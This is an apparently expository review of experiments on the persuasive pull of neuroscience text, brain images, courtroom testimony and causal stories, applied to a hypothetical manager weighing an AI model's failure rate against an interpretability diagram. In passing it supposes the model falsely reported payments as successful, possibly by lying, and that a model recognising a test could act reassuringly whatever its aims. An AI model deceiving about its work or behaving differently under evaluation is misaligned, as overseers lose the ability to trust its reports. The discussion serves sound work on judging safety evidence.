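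Readers' existing opinions also affect how they judge neuroscience. In *The Selective Allure of Neuroscientific Explanations*, Scurich and Shniderman (2014) gave 150 Americans a newspaper article about an invented experiment in which violent offenders had brain scans after watching a video of either an execution or solitary confinement. Depending on the version of the article, a researcher either found that the two groups' scans differed and concluded that the death penalty deters crime, or found no difference and concluded that it doesn't. Supporters and opponents of the death penalty each thought the neuroscience was better when it supported their side. A second experiment with 149 people, about abortion and whether a fetus feels pain, had the same result. Neither experiment included a version without neuroscience, so they can't show whether the brain scans made the article more persuasive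 than other evidence would have.

It can be reasonable to trust a method more when it agrees with you. Suppose a reader thinks a model is 90 per cent likely to be honest, and thinks a new method of reading activations is equally likely to be perfect or no better than a coin toss. If the method indicates deception, she should lower the chance that it is perfect from 50 to 17 per cent. If it indicates honesty, she should raise it to 64 per cent. But both results should change her odds that the model is deceptive by the same factor, tripling them if the method indicates deception and cutting them to a third if it indicates honesty. Scurich and Shniderman measured only what people thought of the neuroscience, so their results don't show whether agreeable and disagreeable findings changed people's beliefs equally.

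Irrelevant mathematics can impress people in much the same way. In *The Nonsense Math Effect* (2012), Eriksson added meaningless mathematics to the abstracts of research papers, and readers thought better of the research unless they were trained in mathematical subjects. The head of product has a diagram and a page of mathematics that gives her failure rate with a margin of error. Someone with no training in statistics might also give that page too much weight, so an experiment that compared it with the diagram would measure only the difference between the two kinds of appeal.

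### How large the effect is

The experiments above used different materials, but several used the same seven-point scale. The table shows how much ratings differed between good and poor explanations, and how much ratings rose on average across both kinds when the experimenters added irrelevant material.

| Experiment | Good minus poor explanations | With minus without irrelevant material |
|---|---|---|
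| Novices, 2008 | 1.16 | about 0.45 |
| Weisberg and colleagues 2015, length experiment | 0.71 | 0.23 |
| Weisberg and colleagues 2015, jargon experiment | 0.71 | 0.32 |
| Hopkins and colleagues, six sciences | 1.23 | 0.22 |

In every row, the quality of the explanation mattered at least twice as much as the irrelevant material. The original result was also the largest, which is common when researchers repeat a striking experiment.

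Bennett and McLaughlin (2023) pooled this research in *Neuroscience Explanations Really Do Satisfy (NERDS)*, a meta-analysis of 60 experiments from 28 publications with 13,088 participants. They measured the effect with Hedges' *g*, the difference between the average ratings of explanations with and without neuroscience, divided by the spread of individual ratings. The pooled effect was 0.25, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.18 to 0.31. At that size, the average rating of an explanation with neuroscience would be higher than about 60 per cent of ratings of the version without it.

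The interval describes only the average effect. Results varied between experiments far more than chance would explain, and a new experiment's true effect would probably fall between −0.22 and 0.72. The researchers estimated that 87 per cent of this variation came from real differences between the experiments. When they removed eight outlying experiments, the pooled effect dropped to 0.20 and the likely range for a new experiment's true effect narrowed to between 0 and 0.40. Some settings may therefore produce no effect.

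When an experiment had more than two conditions, Bennett and McLaughlin compared the strongest version with neuroscience to the strongest version without it, which probably raised their estimate of 0.25. Small studies that found no effect also appear to be missing from the literature, which would raise the estimate further. Only one of the four unpublished studies they located had found a significant effect. However, they averaged over good and circular explanations. If neuroscience mainly improves ratings of circular ones, as it did for the novices in the 2008 study, its effect on those is larger than 0.25.

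Part of the disagreement comes from how experimenters present the material. Neuroscience text had a stronger effect than brain images. The effect was also larger when each person saw material both with and without neuroscience (0.28) than when each person saw only one kind (0.18). The head of product is closer to the people who saw both, because she reads a page of failure rates before a page with a diagram and can compare the two.

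The effect depended even more on what experimenters measured. It was 0.28 when people rated how satisfying or good an explanation was, or how well they felt they understood it, but 0.09 when they said whether they agreed with its conclusion or found it convincing. Bennett and McLaughlin noticed this pattern only after seeing the data, and 11 of the 18 results on agreement came from one closely related set of experiments. But the other seven were just as small, ranging from −0.08 to 0.12.

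In a 2014 experiment by Rhodes, Rodriguez and Shah, adding irrelevant neuroscience to an article raised people's ratings of their own understanding by nearly a standard deviation. It did not make the article more convincing or help people find a flaw in the study the article described.

These results suggest that a diagram would do more to make the head of product feel that she understood the failure than to change her estimate of the risk. They don't show whether she would release the model, because participants in most experiments on agreement had little at stake, whereas she has a product to ship and a board to satisfy. *The Message or the Messenger*, a set of studies with mock jurors, found that satisfaction with an expert's explanation predicted verdicts more reliably than the expert's education or experience did. Much of that evidence is correlational, and jurors may have found the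 explanation more satisfying because they already agreed with the expert.

The experiments also differ from a safety decision because they asked people to take the findings for granted. Hopkins and colleagues told participants that all the findings came from "solid, replicable research" and that only the explanations varied in quality. Fernandez-Duque and colleagues gave similar instructions and found some of the larger effects. Bennett and McLaughlin think neuroscience may appeal to people most when they have no reason to doubt the facts. A reader of a system card does have reason to doubt them, because the developer is reporting on its own product.

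The effect may also be fading as the public grows used to brain scans, which could explain why the replications by Wilson and colleagues failed. Bennett and McLaughlin tested for a trend and found that effects had shrunk by about 1 per cent of a standard deviation a year, which is too little to distinguish from no change.

### What expertise changes

Irrelevant neuroscience seems to fool experts less readily than other people, though some accounts of this research imply that experts are equally susceptible. The experts in the 2008 study rated good explanations lower when they contained irrelevant neuroscience, and Bennett and McLaughlin left experts out of their meta-analysis because earlier studies had found that expertise protects people. The largest direct test since then also found experts less susceptible.

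Väth and colleagues recruited 430 people online, from those without a high-school diploma to professors of neuroscience, and collected 1,624 ratings of the original 18 items. Each person was assigned one good and one circular explanation with neuroscience, and one of each without. Less expert participants gave higher ratings when neuroscience was present, and the difference shrank as expertise grew. In the fitted model, adding neuroscience multiplies the odds of a higher rating by about 2.7 for people with no diploma, makes almost no difference for people with a degree in natural science, and cuts the odds by about 40 per cent for the most senior neuroscientists. The model assumes that the effect changes steadily from one level of expertise to the next, so the level at which it disappears is approximate.

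Väth and colleagues did not find the original interaction with explanation quality. In the 2008 study, neuroscience improved judgments of circular explanations but not good ones, whereas here it affected both kinds similarly. The best-fitting model in the 2015 length experiment also had no such interaction. Väth and colleagues may have missed an interaction, however, because they had fewer than half of their planned 1,000 participants. They also moved the neuroscience into a separate sentence in every item, which may have made its irrelevance easier to see.

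Experts in this study resisted the neuroscience but were no better than other people at telling good explanations from circular ones. Across all participants, good explanations averaged 0.89 and circular ones 0.20, a small gap given that the circular ones explained nothing. Some people who had held academic posts for years gave circular explanations two or three points out of three. The finding that a person read also affected the rating about as much as the quality of the explanation did. The results of an experiment with a single circuit diagram would therefore depend as much on that diagram as on the effect of diagrams in general.

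In classes held since 2008, 887 biology and biochemistry students at the University of Göttingen each rated one explanation of the curse of knowledge on a scale from −2 to 2. The good explanation scored 0.83 without neuroscience and 0.28 with it, while the circular one scored −0.04 without it and 0.07 with it. These students reacted more like the experts in the 2008 study than like the novices. Small samples can be misleading here, because individual classes varied widely and the pattern became stable only after about 400 ratings.

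Whether expertise protects people from being swayed by irrelevant neuroscience also depends on their field. In *Does expertise moderate the seductive allure of reductive explanations?*, Hopkins, Weisberg and Taylor (2019) recruited 580 people with graduate training in six sciences or in philosophy. Bennett and McLaughlin take the results to mean that scientists from other fields still respond to irrelevant neuroscience, and that protection requires roughly an undergraduate degree in a relevant subject. A little knowledge may even make people more susceptible. In the 2008 study, neuroscience students liked the added material more than novices did, and in the 2015 choice experiment, undergraduates cited the brain as a reason to favour an explanation about twice as often as online workers did.

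### Which readers of safety evidence resemble the novices

Most journalists, legislators and members of the public know about as much about a model's internals as the 2008 novices knew about the frontal lobe. The course students may be a better match for many people who work on AI policy or run products built on AI. These people recognise terms such as "feature", "probe" and "circuit" but can't judge a particular result. If the 2008 students are any guide, a short course in interpretability won't stop them from being swayed by irrelevant mechanistic detail.

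Machine-learning engineers who don't work on interpretability resemble the scientists from other fields. They understand the network and may distrust the label on a feature, but being good at training models doesn't make them good at judging explanations of them. An engineer on the head of product's team could assure her that the diagram was technically competent without knowing how often such diagrams are wrong.

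Interpretability researchers are the closest counterpart to the neuroscientists in these experiments, but they may be less protected against irrelevant explanations. To reject a finding as irrelevant, an expert must know what a relevant one would look like. The neuroscientists could dismiss a sentence about the frontal lobe because their field has long experience judging such claims. Interpretability is younger, and its researchers often lack the confirmed cases they would need to measure the error rates of tools such as deception detectors.

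### Whether internal evidence is irrelevant in the same way

The attribution graph in the 491 case gave Anthropic's researchers a reason to prefer one explanation of the error over another, whereas the sentences about the frontal lobe gave no such reason for explanations of the curse of knowledge. Readers who are more satisfied with an explanation after seeing such a graph may therefore be justified. If a repeat of the 2008 experiment with real circuit diagrams produced higher ratings, that would not demonstrate a bias.

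But a diagram may contain both relevant and irrelevant material. In the head of product's diagram, the boxes "payment requested" and "report success" would probably appear whether the model had slipped or lied. They are new labels for what the transcript already shows, much as "fusiform face area" was a new label for the processing of faces. Only the third box, "list almost complete", helps her tell a slip from a lie, because a nearly finished list is more likely to cause a slip.

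Suppose that box would appear in 60 per cent of diagrams of slips and 20 per cent of diagrams of lies, giving a likelihood ratio of one third for lying. If she began with a 10 per cent chance that the model had lied, she should now put it at 3.6 per cent. If she counted the three boxes as separate pieces of evidence, each as strong as that one, she would put it at 0.4 per cent, about a ninth of the correct figure, even though the other two boxes added no information.

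Researchers could test whether readers make this mistake by taking a diagram whose evidential value they had already measured, adding boxes that only restate the behaviour, and checking whether readers' estimates of the risk changed further. As in the 2008 design, the additions would provide no evidence, so any further change would be an error. Readers would also have the harder task, as with a real diagram, of working out which boxes are evidence and which are only description.

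## Experiments with brain images and court decisions

In most of the seductive allure experiments, the irrelevant neuroscience was a sentence or two of text. The head of product also has a drawing in front of her, and many psychologists and lawyers have suspected that a picture of the brain persuades people more than words about it. *Look Again* (Hook and Farah, 2013) lists writers who were calling brain scans "seductive" as early as 1996. The best-known evidence for this suspicion came from *Seeing is believing* (McCabe and Castel, 2008), but larger experiments have since mostly contradicted it.

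### The original finding and its replications

McCabe and Castel gave 156 students three invented news articles about brain research, each containing a reasoning error. One article concluded that watching television improves people's arithmetic, because television and arithmetic both activate the brain's temporal lobe. Each student read one article with a brain image, one with a bar graph and one with neither, then rated on a four-point scale whether the reasoning made sense. Articles with a brain image scored highest, and the bar graphs made no difference.

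In the next experiment, 128 students each read two of the articles, one with a brain image and the other with a coloured map of brain activity that was equally complicated but harder to recognise as a brain. Articles with the brain image again scored higher, but the difference falls just short of significance on the usual two-sided test. In the last experiment, 108 students read a real BBC article, "Brain Scans Can Detect Criminals". Those who saw it with a brain image agreed more strongly that brain imaging can work as a lie detector. The three effects were 0.26, 0.20 and 0.40 relative to the spread of individual ratings.

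Critics objected that the brain images and bar graphs did not contain the same information. The bar graph gave the total activity in the temporal lobe during each task, while the brain image also showed that the active patches had similar shapes and positions in both tasks. The article's argument relied on the similarity between the tasks, so the image gave it extra support. Readers who trusted the article more after seeing the image may have been responding to this evidence.

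Michael, Newman and colleagues (2013), in *On the (non)persuasive power of a brain image*, wanted to build on the BBC-article experiment, which had produced the largest effect, but had trouble reproducing it. They then repeated it ten times with 1,971 people, including students, members of the public and online workers. Combining their results with the original data, they estimated that a brain image raises agreement by 0.07 points on the four-point scale (95 per cent interval 0.00 to 0.14), compared with the original estimate of 0.26. A rise of 0.07 is equivalent to 7 readers in 100 moving up one step, say from "disagree" to "agree", while the rest did not change. The effect did not depend on readers' age or education.

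One possible explanation was that the public had become more sceptical of neuroscience since 2008. To check, Michael and colleagues also ran five replications of the experiment in which Weisberg and colleagues added neuroscience text to circular explanations. The text still raised ratings by 0.40 points on a seven-point scale, with an interval from 0.23 to 0.57. As a share of the scale, that is nearly three times the effect of the image. Bennett and McLaughlin's meta-analysis also found a weaker effect for images than for text. However, McCabe and Castel added their image to an article that already discussed neuroscience, so the text may have produced most of the persuasive effect before readers looked at the image.

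Other researchers found similar results with other materials. Gruber and Dickerson (2012) showed students an article with a brain image, an artist's drawing of a head, a picture from a film or no image, and found no differences in how the students judged it. Hook and Farah ran three experiments with 988 people in total. In the smallest, 180 people rated short research summaries as more interesting with brain images (78 out of 100) than with photographs or bar charts (70 each), but the images didn't significantly improve ratings of the reasoning. In the two larger experiments, which used real news stories, the images had no effect on any rating, including interest.

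Hook and Farah also tested a popular explanation for the appeal of brain scans, that people who think the mind is separate from the body are surprised to see a thought in the brain. They asked participants about this belief and found that brain images affected those who held it no differently from anyone else. *Free Will and the Brain Disease Model of Addiction* (Racine, Sattler and Escande, 2017) reports a German experiment with 2,378 people, which tested whether neuroscience presented as text, a brain image or both would make people attribute less free will to somebody with an addiction. The neuroscience lowered ratings of volition for cocaine users but not for drinkers, and respondents' characteristics, such as education, mattered more.

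### Which images persuade, and when

If brain images have any effect, it could depend on what they look like. In *Different clues from different views*, Keehner, Mayberry and Fischer (2011) had 31 people rate five styles of brain image for qualities such as realism and complexity. They then gave 122 other people five invented articles, each with a different style of image. Three-dimensional images made the articles more credible, but Hook and Farah point out that this result holds only without a correction for the number of qualities tested. Every article came with a brain image, so the study could compare the styles only with one another.

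The strongest remaining evidence for an image effect comes from experiments in which people could compare articles. *Neuroimagery and the Jury* (Ware, Jones and Schweitzer, 2014) describes five experiments that Schweitzer ran with Baker and Risko. People who read a single scientific argument found it equally persuasive with or without a brain image. The effect appeared when they read a second argument. Those who had seen an image with the first were unimpressed if the second lacked one, and those who had not were quite impressed if the second had one. A later review, *Making sense of research on the neuroimage bias* (2017), also concludes that the bias re-emerges under certain circumstances.

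### Testimony and images in mock trials

Experiments on criminal trials come closer to decisions with consequences than ratings of news articles do, because they ask people to choose a verdict or a sentence. Defence lawyers have used brain scans for decades. At the trial of John Hinckley, who tried to assassinate President Reagan in 1981, they showed a scan of his brain to support a diagnosis of schizophrenia, and the jury found him not guilty by reason of insanity. The case doesn't show how much the scan contributed to the verdict. People still worry about the influence of such scans. Stanford Law School's *Neuroimaging Evidence in Criminal Cases* (2026) asks readers to imagine being jurors in front of a large monitor of colourful scans.

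In a mock-juror experiment, people read a summary of a case and give a verdict, and researchers vary the evidence between groups. To isolate the effect of a brain scan, they need one group that hears an expert describe the brain damage and another that hears the same testimony and also sees the scan. A third group that hears no neuroscience lets them measure the effect of the testimony alone.

An influential early study did not separate the effect of brain scans from that of the testimony presented with them. In *The Effects of Neuroimaging and Brain Injury On Insanity Defenses*, Gurley and Marcus (2008) gave 396 people a murder case and asked for a verdict of guilty or not guilty by reason of insanity. They varied the defendant's diagnosis (psychosis or psychopathy), whether scans showed a brain lesion, and whether witnesses described a car accident that had injured his brain. The lesion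 and the accident each made an insanity verdict more likely. But according to a review of this research, *Neuroscientific evidence in the courtroom* (Aono, Yaffe and Kober, 2019), the scans came with testimony that linked such damage to poor impulse control. That testimony alone could have changed the verdicts.

Schweitzer, Saks, Murphy and colleagues (2011), in *Neuroimages as evidence in a mens rea defense*, separated the effect of a brain scan from that of expert testimony in four experiments, with between 237 and 512 people in each. The defendant faced a charge of violent crime, and his lawyer argued that a neurological defect had left him unable to form the intent the charge required. Some jurors read only this argument, some also read a neuroscientist's testimony about his frontal lobe, and some read the testimony and saw the scan. In the pooled results, people who got both testimony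 and scan gave 12 per cent fewer guilty verdicts than people who got neither, but adding the scan to the testimony made no significant difference to verdicts or sentences.

In a separate experiment with 1,170 people, Schweitzer and Saks (2011) tested how brain scans affect judgments about an insanity defense. Jurors who saw a scan were more likely to excuse the defendant than jurors who heard from a clinical psychologist or no expert at all, but no more likely than jurors who heard neuroscience testimony without a scan.

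Greene and Cahill (2012) found the largest effect of testimony. Their 208 mock jurors chose between death and life in prison for a man who had murdered his cellmate and had a diagnosis of psychosis. Some heard only the diagnosis, some also heard about neuropsychological tests that suggested frontal brain damage, and some heard about the tests and saw brain images. When the prosecution's expert called the man a high risk for future violence, jurors who heard about the tests were 12 times less likely to choose death than those who heard only the diagnosis. Those who also saw images were 22 times less likely. The difference between 12 and 22 was well within chance, since only about 35 people read each version of the case. When the expert called the man low-risk, neither kind of evidence changed the sentence. The jurors were all psychology undergraduates, as Discover's *Do Brain Scans Sway Juries?*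 notes, and they may respect psychological tests more than most jurors do.

*The impact of neuroimages in the sentencing phase of capital trials* (Saks, Schweitzer, Aharoni and colleagues, 2014) reports two larger experiments on death sentences, with 825 and 882 people. *The role of neurological and psychological explanations in legal judgments* (Marshall, Lilienfeld and colleagues, 2017) asked mock jurors to sentence a murderer with psychopathy. The table gives the results Aono and colleagues report for the experiments that tested both testimony and images.

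| Experiment | Choice | Neuroscience testimony, against a case without it | Image added to the testimony |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schweitzer and colleagues, pooled | Verdict and sentence | No change | No change |
| Greene and Cahill | Death or life in prison | Fewer death sentences for a high-risk defendant | No change |
| Saks and colleagues, 825 people | Death or life in prison | Fewer death sentences for a defendant with schizophrenia | No change |
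| Marshall and colleagues | Length of sentence | No change | No change |

Aono and colleagues list 11 experiments in which mock jurors heard the same kind of expert with a brain image, without one, or with a bar graph in its place. The image did not significantly change the verdict or sentence in any of them. But Ware and colleagues, one of whom worked on the death-penalty experiments, report that adding an image to neuroscience testimony made people less likely to choose death for a psychopathic defendant. Aono and colleagues cover only one of those experiments, the one with 825 people, which may explain why they list no such effect.

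Testimony about a scan can also hurt a defendant. In an experiment by McCabe, Castel and Rhodes (2011), mock jurors convicted more often when evidence that the defendant was lying came from fMRI, which tracks blood oxygen in the brain, than when it came from a polygraph or thermal images of his face. Hook and Farah note that the jurors saw no brain images, and that the effect disappeared when a cross-examination criticised the lie-detection methods. Someone judging an AI model's safety may similarly give too much weight to a deception probe's output if they aren't told about the probe's errors.

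### Judges and a psychopathic offender

Judges are a better comparison for safety officials than students are because sentencing people is part of their job. In *The double-edged sword*, Aspinwall, Brown and Tabery (2012) gave 181 state trial judges in the United States a hypothetical case, based on a real one, about an offender with psychopathy. Some judges also read expert testimony about a biological cause of the condition. The average sentence for aggravated battery was about 14 years without this testimony and 13 years with it, according to Science News' *Psychopaths get time off for bad brains*. Both are well above the nine-year average for offenders without psychopathy in real courts.

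Judges generally counted psychopathy as a reason for a longer sentence, but the biological testimony led them to give it less weight. Some thought the testimony supported both a shorter and a longer sentence, because a man with a biological disorder might be less to blame but more likely to offend again. The Psychologist quotes one judge who decided that "these factors balance out".

The year taken off the sentence does not prove that the judges overweighted the testimony. Weisberg and colleagues deliberately added irrelevant neuroscience, but this testimony was not designed to be irrelevant. Whether a biological cause should shorten a sentence is a moral and legal question on which judges can reasonably disagree. *Reconciling the opposing effects of neurobiological evidence on criminal sentencing judgments* (Allen, Vold and colleagues, 2019) describes the legal scholar Stephen Morse's firm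 view on it. Morse argues that anyone who excuses a person merely because a behaviour has a physical cause commits the "fundamental psycholegal error", since all behaviour has one.

The head of product can make the same error. Everything a language model does has a mechanism, including lying, so the mere existence of a mechanism behind the false payment reports should not reassure her. Her diagram should reassure her only to the extent that the mechanism it shows is more likely in an honest model than in a deceptive one.

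### Why a mechanism can push a decision either way

Allen and colleagues tested in one experiment whether brain evidence could both shorten a prison sentence and lengthen involuntary hospitalisation. They asked 330 people to act as judges in a sexual assault case and to set a prison term and a term of involuntary hospitalisation to follow it, each from zero to four years. Some read that neurologists had found a large tumour in a region of the defendant's brain involved in impulse control. Others read that psychologists had diagnosed him with an impulse control disorder, or that he was healthy.

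| Defendant | Prison (years) | Hospital (years) | Total (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tumour | 0.95 | 1.99 | 2.94 |
| Psychological disorder | 1.65 | 1.64 | 3.29 |
| Healthy | 2.49 | 0.46 | 2.95 |

The tumour cut the prison term by more than half compared with the healthy defendant, but the total time in custody was the same because hospital time made up the difference. If participants had been asked only about prison, the results would have shown just a strong mitigating effect. People gave the man with the tumour less prison time because they held him less responsible. It is less clear why they gave him slightly more hospital time than the man with the disorder, since they did not think him more dangerous. Allen and colleagues suggest that they may have felt a greater obligation to care for him. These two defendants also had different conditions as well as different kinds of evidence, so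 comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the evidence.

Learning the mechanism behind an act can change both how much blame it deserves and what we expect to happen next, and one may improve while the other gets worse. A court has to consider blame, but the head of product only needs to predict what the model will do if she releases it. She should therefore be wary of feeling relieved for the same reasons a juror might be lenient. Learning that the model "didn't mean it" makes a hidden aim less likely, but it may raise the expected number of false reports.

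Suppose the diagram correctly shows that the model reports success out of habit when a payment comes last on a nearly finished list. Suppose also that payments came last in a tenth of the simulated tasks but will come last in half of her customers' tasks. The failures, which occurred in 0.7 per cent of the simulated tasks, would then all have come from that tenth, where the failure rate was 7 per cent. In real use the overall rate would be 3.5 per cent, five times what the testers measured. The diagram would therefore justify more concern about errors in the books, even though it would reduce concern about deception.

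### Why a higher rating need not change a decision

In several of the trial experiments, neuroscientific evidence changed people's beliefs about the defendant without changing the verdict or sentence they chose. Schweitzer and colleagues found that it was better than clinical psychology at convincing jurors that a disorder had reduced the defendant's control over his actions, but verdicts stayed the same. Marshall and colleagues found that people given a neurological explanation thought a psychopathic offender was less dangerous and more treatable, but did not give him a shorter sentence.

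One reason is that a verdict has a threshold, as the head of product's decision does. If jurors' estimates of the chance that a defendant could control himself are spread evenly between 40 and 100 per cent, and each juror convicts above 70, half of them convict. If testimony then lowers every estimate by 3 points, only the jurors who were between 70 and 73 change their verdict, and the conviction rate falls to 45 per cent.

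The threshold also makes the change harder to detect. A researcher would need about 1,560 people in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the drop in convictions, but only about 520 to detect the 3-point change in the estimates themselves. Most of the mock-juror experiments had far fewer than 1,560 people per group, so many of those that found no change in verdict could have missed a small one. They rule out a large effect of images much more convincingly than a small one.

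The influence of neuroscience testimony also depends on the question being decided. Across the studies that Aono and colleagues reviewed, such testimony, with or without images, affected choices between death and life in prison and between guilt and insanity, but rarely changed the length of a prison term. They suggest that jurors weigh evidence according to what they must decide, so a juror deciding whether a man was insane attends closely to his brain. If that is right, evidence about a model's internals should have more influence on someone asking whether it has hidden aims than on someone asking whether it is accurate enough to keep accounts.

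### From brain scans to circuit diagrams

These experiments give little reason to think that a picture from inside a model persuades people merely because it is a picture. If circuit diagrams affect readers the way brain scans do, adding one to a system card that already describes the mechanism in words would barely change how much readers agree with the card. But circuit diagrams differ from the brain images that psychologists tested in ways that could matter.

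Michael and colleagues suggest that a brain image may be no more helpful than an ink blot to someone who doesn't know what the frontal lobes do. They contrast it with pictures that do help, such as a drawing of how a bicycle pump works, and note that people tend to treat the feeling that something is easy to understand as a sign that it is true. A circuit diagram is more like the pump drawing, because its boxes contain ordinary phrases and a reader can follow its arrows without knowing anything about neural networks. It might therefore persuade people where a brain scan does not, and it could be just as persuasive if its labels were wrong.

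A brain scan shows where activity changed, and any causal explanation has to come from the accompanying text. A circuit diagram includes a causal explanation, because its arrows represent one part as driving another. Neuroscience text has influenced people's judgments more reliably than brain images have, so a circuit diagram's effect may be closer to that of text.

Feature visualisations fall somewhere between the two. Those for language models are mostly text, so readers respond to words. Those for image models may be pictures in which viewers recognise an eye or a wheel, whereas few viewers could recognise what a patch of colour on a brain represents.

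The philosopher Adina Roskies argues that brain images are compelling partly because people see them as something like photographs of the brain at work, and that this comparison is misleading. Researchers compute an attribution graph for one input after the model is built, and they write the labels themselves. A reader is unlikely to mistake the graph for a photograph, but might mistake it for a wiring plan that engineers drew before building the model.

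Circuit diagrams may also contain evidence that appears nowhere else, as the attribution graph in the 491 case did, whereas the brain images mostly repeated information from the article or the testimony.

According to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Actions Speak Louder than Images*, courts should presume that behavioural evidence outweighs neuroscience when the two conflict, and treat valid neuroscience as the deciding factor only when the behaviour is unclear. That rule would suit the head of product's question about how often payments go wrong, but it works badly for hidden aims, because a model that recognises a test can produce clear and reassuring behaviour whatever its aims.

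She should be most careful when comparing models. If two suppliers offer her bookkeeping models with the same failure rate and only one includes a circuit diagram, she is in the same position as the readers who saw one argument with a brain image and another without. The supplier with no diagram may seem to understand its product less well, even if the other supplier's diagram is wrong.

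## Experiments that set a causal story against statistics

The head of product has a failure rate on one page and an explanation of how a failure happened on the other. We can learn little about which page she would rely on from the experiments with neuroscience and brain scans, because most of them compared an explanation with a more elaborate version of the same explanation. Other psychologists have given people statistics with a causal story, then varied the story while keeping the statistics the same. They found that a causal story can lead people to ignore statistics, but it can also help them use statistics they would otherwise have ignored.

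### What people ask when something goes wrong

In a series of studies, Ahn et al. (1995), in *The Role of Covariation Versus Mechanism Information in Causal Attribution*, found that people looking for a cause prefer to ask about mechanisms rather than covariation, meaning data on what varies with what. To explain why John had an accident on Route 7 yesterday, for instance, they would rather know whether he had been drinking than whether other drivers crashed there too or whether he often crashes elsewhere. Earlier theories of how people find causes had centred on covariation.

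If the head of product is like these people, she will first ask what made the model produce the 14 false payment reports. She can get an answer from the diagram but not from the failure rate. Her preference is sensible up to a point, since a pattern in the failures could have many causes. But she may never ask the covariation question, whether the failures cluster in tasks where the payment comes last, even though the answer would test the diagram. Ahn et al. studied which information people want, so their results don't show how much a mechanism would change her estimate of the risk.

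### When people leave a statistic out

The cab problem, which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman made famous in the early 1980s, measures the error numerically. In a city where 85 per cent of cabs are Green and 15 per cent are Blue, a cab causes a hit-and-run accident at night. A witness says the cab was Blue, and when the court tests him in similar light, he identifies each colour correctly 80 per cent of the time. How likely is it that the cab was Blue?

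Before the witness speaks, the odds that the cab is Blue are 15 to 85. He is four times as likely to say "Blue" when the cab is Blue as when it is Green, so his evidence has a likelihood ratio of 4. The odds become 60 to 85, a probability of 41 per cent, so the cab is still more likely to be Green. Sloman (2003), in *Causal Models can be Used to Predict Base-Rate Neglect*, reports that the median answer in the original study was 80 per cent. Going from 15 to 80 per cent multiplies the odds by about 23, so people gave the witness far more weight than his evidence justified and neglected the base rate, the share of Blue cabs in the city.

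Tversky and Kahneman then changed one sentence, so that the two companies were about equal in size but Green cabs were involved in 85 per cent of accidents. The arithmetic was the same, yet the median answer fell to 60 per cent. Fleet size doesn't explain why a particular crash happened, whereas a bad accident record suggests careless drivers, and people seemed readier to use a statistic that fitted a causal story.

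That result is less reliable than its fame suggests. Sloman gave the two versions to 337 people online, and the median answer to both was 75 per cent. Over a third of the participants answered exactly 80, and six gave the correct 41. Each person's view of what was relevant did predict their answer. People who thought only the witness mattered gave median answers close to 80. Those who thought the base rate mattered too gave median answers of 46 to 50 if they saw the cab problem first, and 60 to 68 if they answered the questions about relevance first. Sloman admits that some may have meant relevance in a general sense and not a causal link.

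People can also accept a statistic and refuse to act on it. Sloman describes experiments by Wells (1992), who told students and experienced judges what share of the buses passing the scene of an accident belonged to one company. They used that share to estimate how likely it was that the company's bus was responsible, but they would not find against the company on that basis. Courts have good reason to refuse, because nobody should be punished for belonging to a group. That reason doesn't apply to a decision about releasing a model, which punishes nobody. Still, a board that hears "the model may be deceptive" as an accusation might demand a mechanistic explanation before holding the model back, however bad the test results were.

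When deception is rare, ignoring base rates makes a model look more dangerous than it is. Suppose one in ten false reports from similar models has turned out to be a lie, and a diagram correctly distinguishes lies from honest mistakes 80 per cent of the time. If the diagram indicates a lie, the chance of a lie is 31 per cent, but someone who ignored the base rate would say 80. If it indicates a mistake, the chance of a lie is 2.7 per cent, but the same person would say 20.

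A causal explanation can also lead people to use a statistic they would otherwise neglect. In a common form of the mammogram problem, 80 per cent of women with breast cancer test positive, and so do 15 per cent of women without it. If 1 per cent of women have cancer, a woman who tests positive has about a 5 per cent chance of having it, though many people answer far higher. A causal version states that 30 per cent of women have a harmless cyst and that half of those test positive, which gives the same 15 per cent but explains the false positives. Krynski and Tenenbaum reported in 2007 that people did better when given a cause like this, and Krynski (2006), in *The Role of Temporal Factors and Prior Knowledge in Causal Learning*, had already argued that causal reasoning explains much of base-rate neglect. On their account, people first build a causal model and then look for numbers to put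 in it, and a false-positive rate with no stated cause has no place in that model.

This predicts that some mechanistic detail would make readers of safety evidence more accurate. A detector that gives a false alarm on 20 per cent of honest models may worry a reader too much if she sees only the alarm and the percentage. She might make better use of the 20 per cent if she learned that the detector also responds to honest models that happen to be discussing fraud. (Other researchers have helped people with these problems by replacing percentages with counts.)

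### The same numbers with different arrows

In *Non-Bayesian Inference*, Bes, Sloman and colleagues (2012) describe the experiment most similar to asking people to judge a model from a circuit diagram and a failure rate. They gave 144 students in Toulouse short reports of supposed research findings. According to one report, muscle tone, magnesium level and quality of sleep are all high in 40 per cent of people, all low in another 40 per cent, and mixed in the rest. The students then saw a diagram linking the three with arrows and answered questions to check that they had understood it. Finally, they estimated the chance that Mary, who sleeps well, has good muscle tone.

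The reports differed only in their arrows. In some, the arrows formed a chain from the known fact to the one the student had to judge, such as good sleep raising magnesium and magnesium improving muscle tone. In others, the chain ran the opposite way, magnesium caused both good sleep and better muscle tone, or there was no diagram. Students gave the highest estimates when the chain ran from the known fact to the unknown one and the lowest when the two facts shared a cause. The standardised difference between chains and common causes was 0.56, about twice the average effect of irrelevant neuroscience on ratings of explanations.

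A careful reader's own beliefs about how strongly causes work might lead her to change her estimate a little when the arrows change. Bes and colleagues argue that, on reasonable assumptions, her estimate for a common cause should fall between her estimates for the two chains, but the students' estimates fell below both. The researchers propose that people turn the statistics into a causal account and judge from that account. For 57 of the 144 students, the choice of diagram made no reliable difference.

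If the head of product behaves like the majority, the arrows in her diagram could change her estimate of how often payments go wrong even if the test results stay the same. An arrow straight from "list almost complete" to "report success" might lead her to think false reports are more likely on long lists than the data justify. That would be overweighting, though the students could probably ignore their percentages more easily than she could ignore a failure rate at the top of a page.

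### Explanations that outlive their evidence

Findings about a model's internals sometimes turn out to be wrong. A researcher may discover a month after the release that the feature labelled "list almost complete" responds to something else. The head of product should then return to the estimate she had before seeing the diagram.

In *Perseverance of Social Theories*, Anderson, Lepper and Ross (1980) gave 60 Stanford students files on two firefighters, one successful and one not. Each file included the man's answers to a test of his willingness to take risks. For half the students, the successful man's answers were risky, and for the other half they were cautious. Some students wrote an explanation of the link between risk-taking and success. The researchers then told most of the students that the files were invented, and asked all 60 how often good and poor firefighters would choose the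 risky answer on new questions.

Each student's score was the percentage of risky choices they expected from good firefighters minus the percentage they expected from poor ones. Among students who were not told the files were fake, the average scores of the two halves of the class were 81 points apart. Learning that the files were fake should have closed the gap, but it was still 36 points among students who had written nothing and 68 points among those who had written an explanation.

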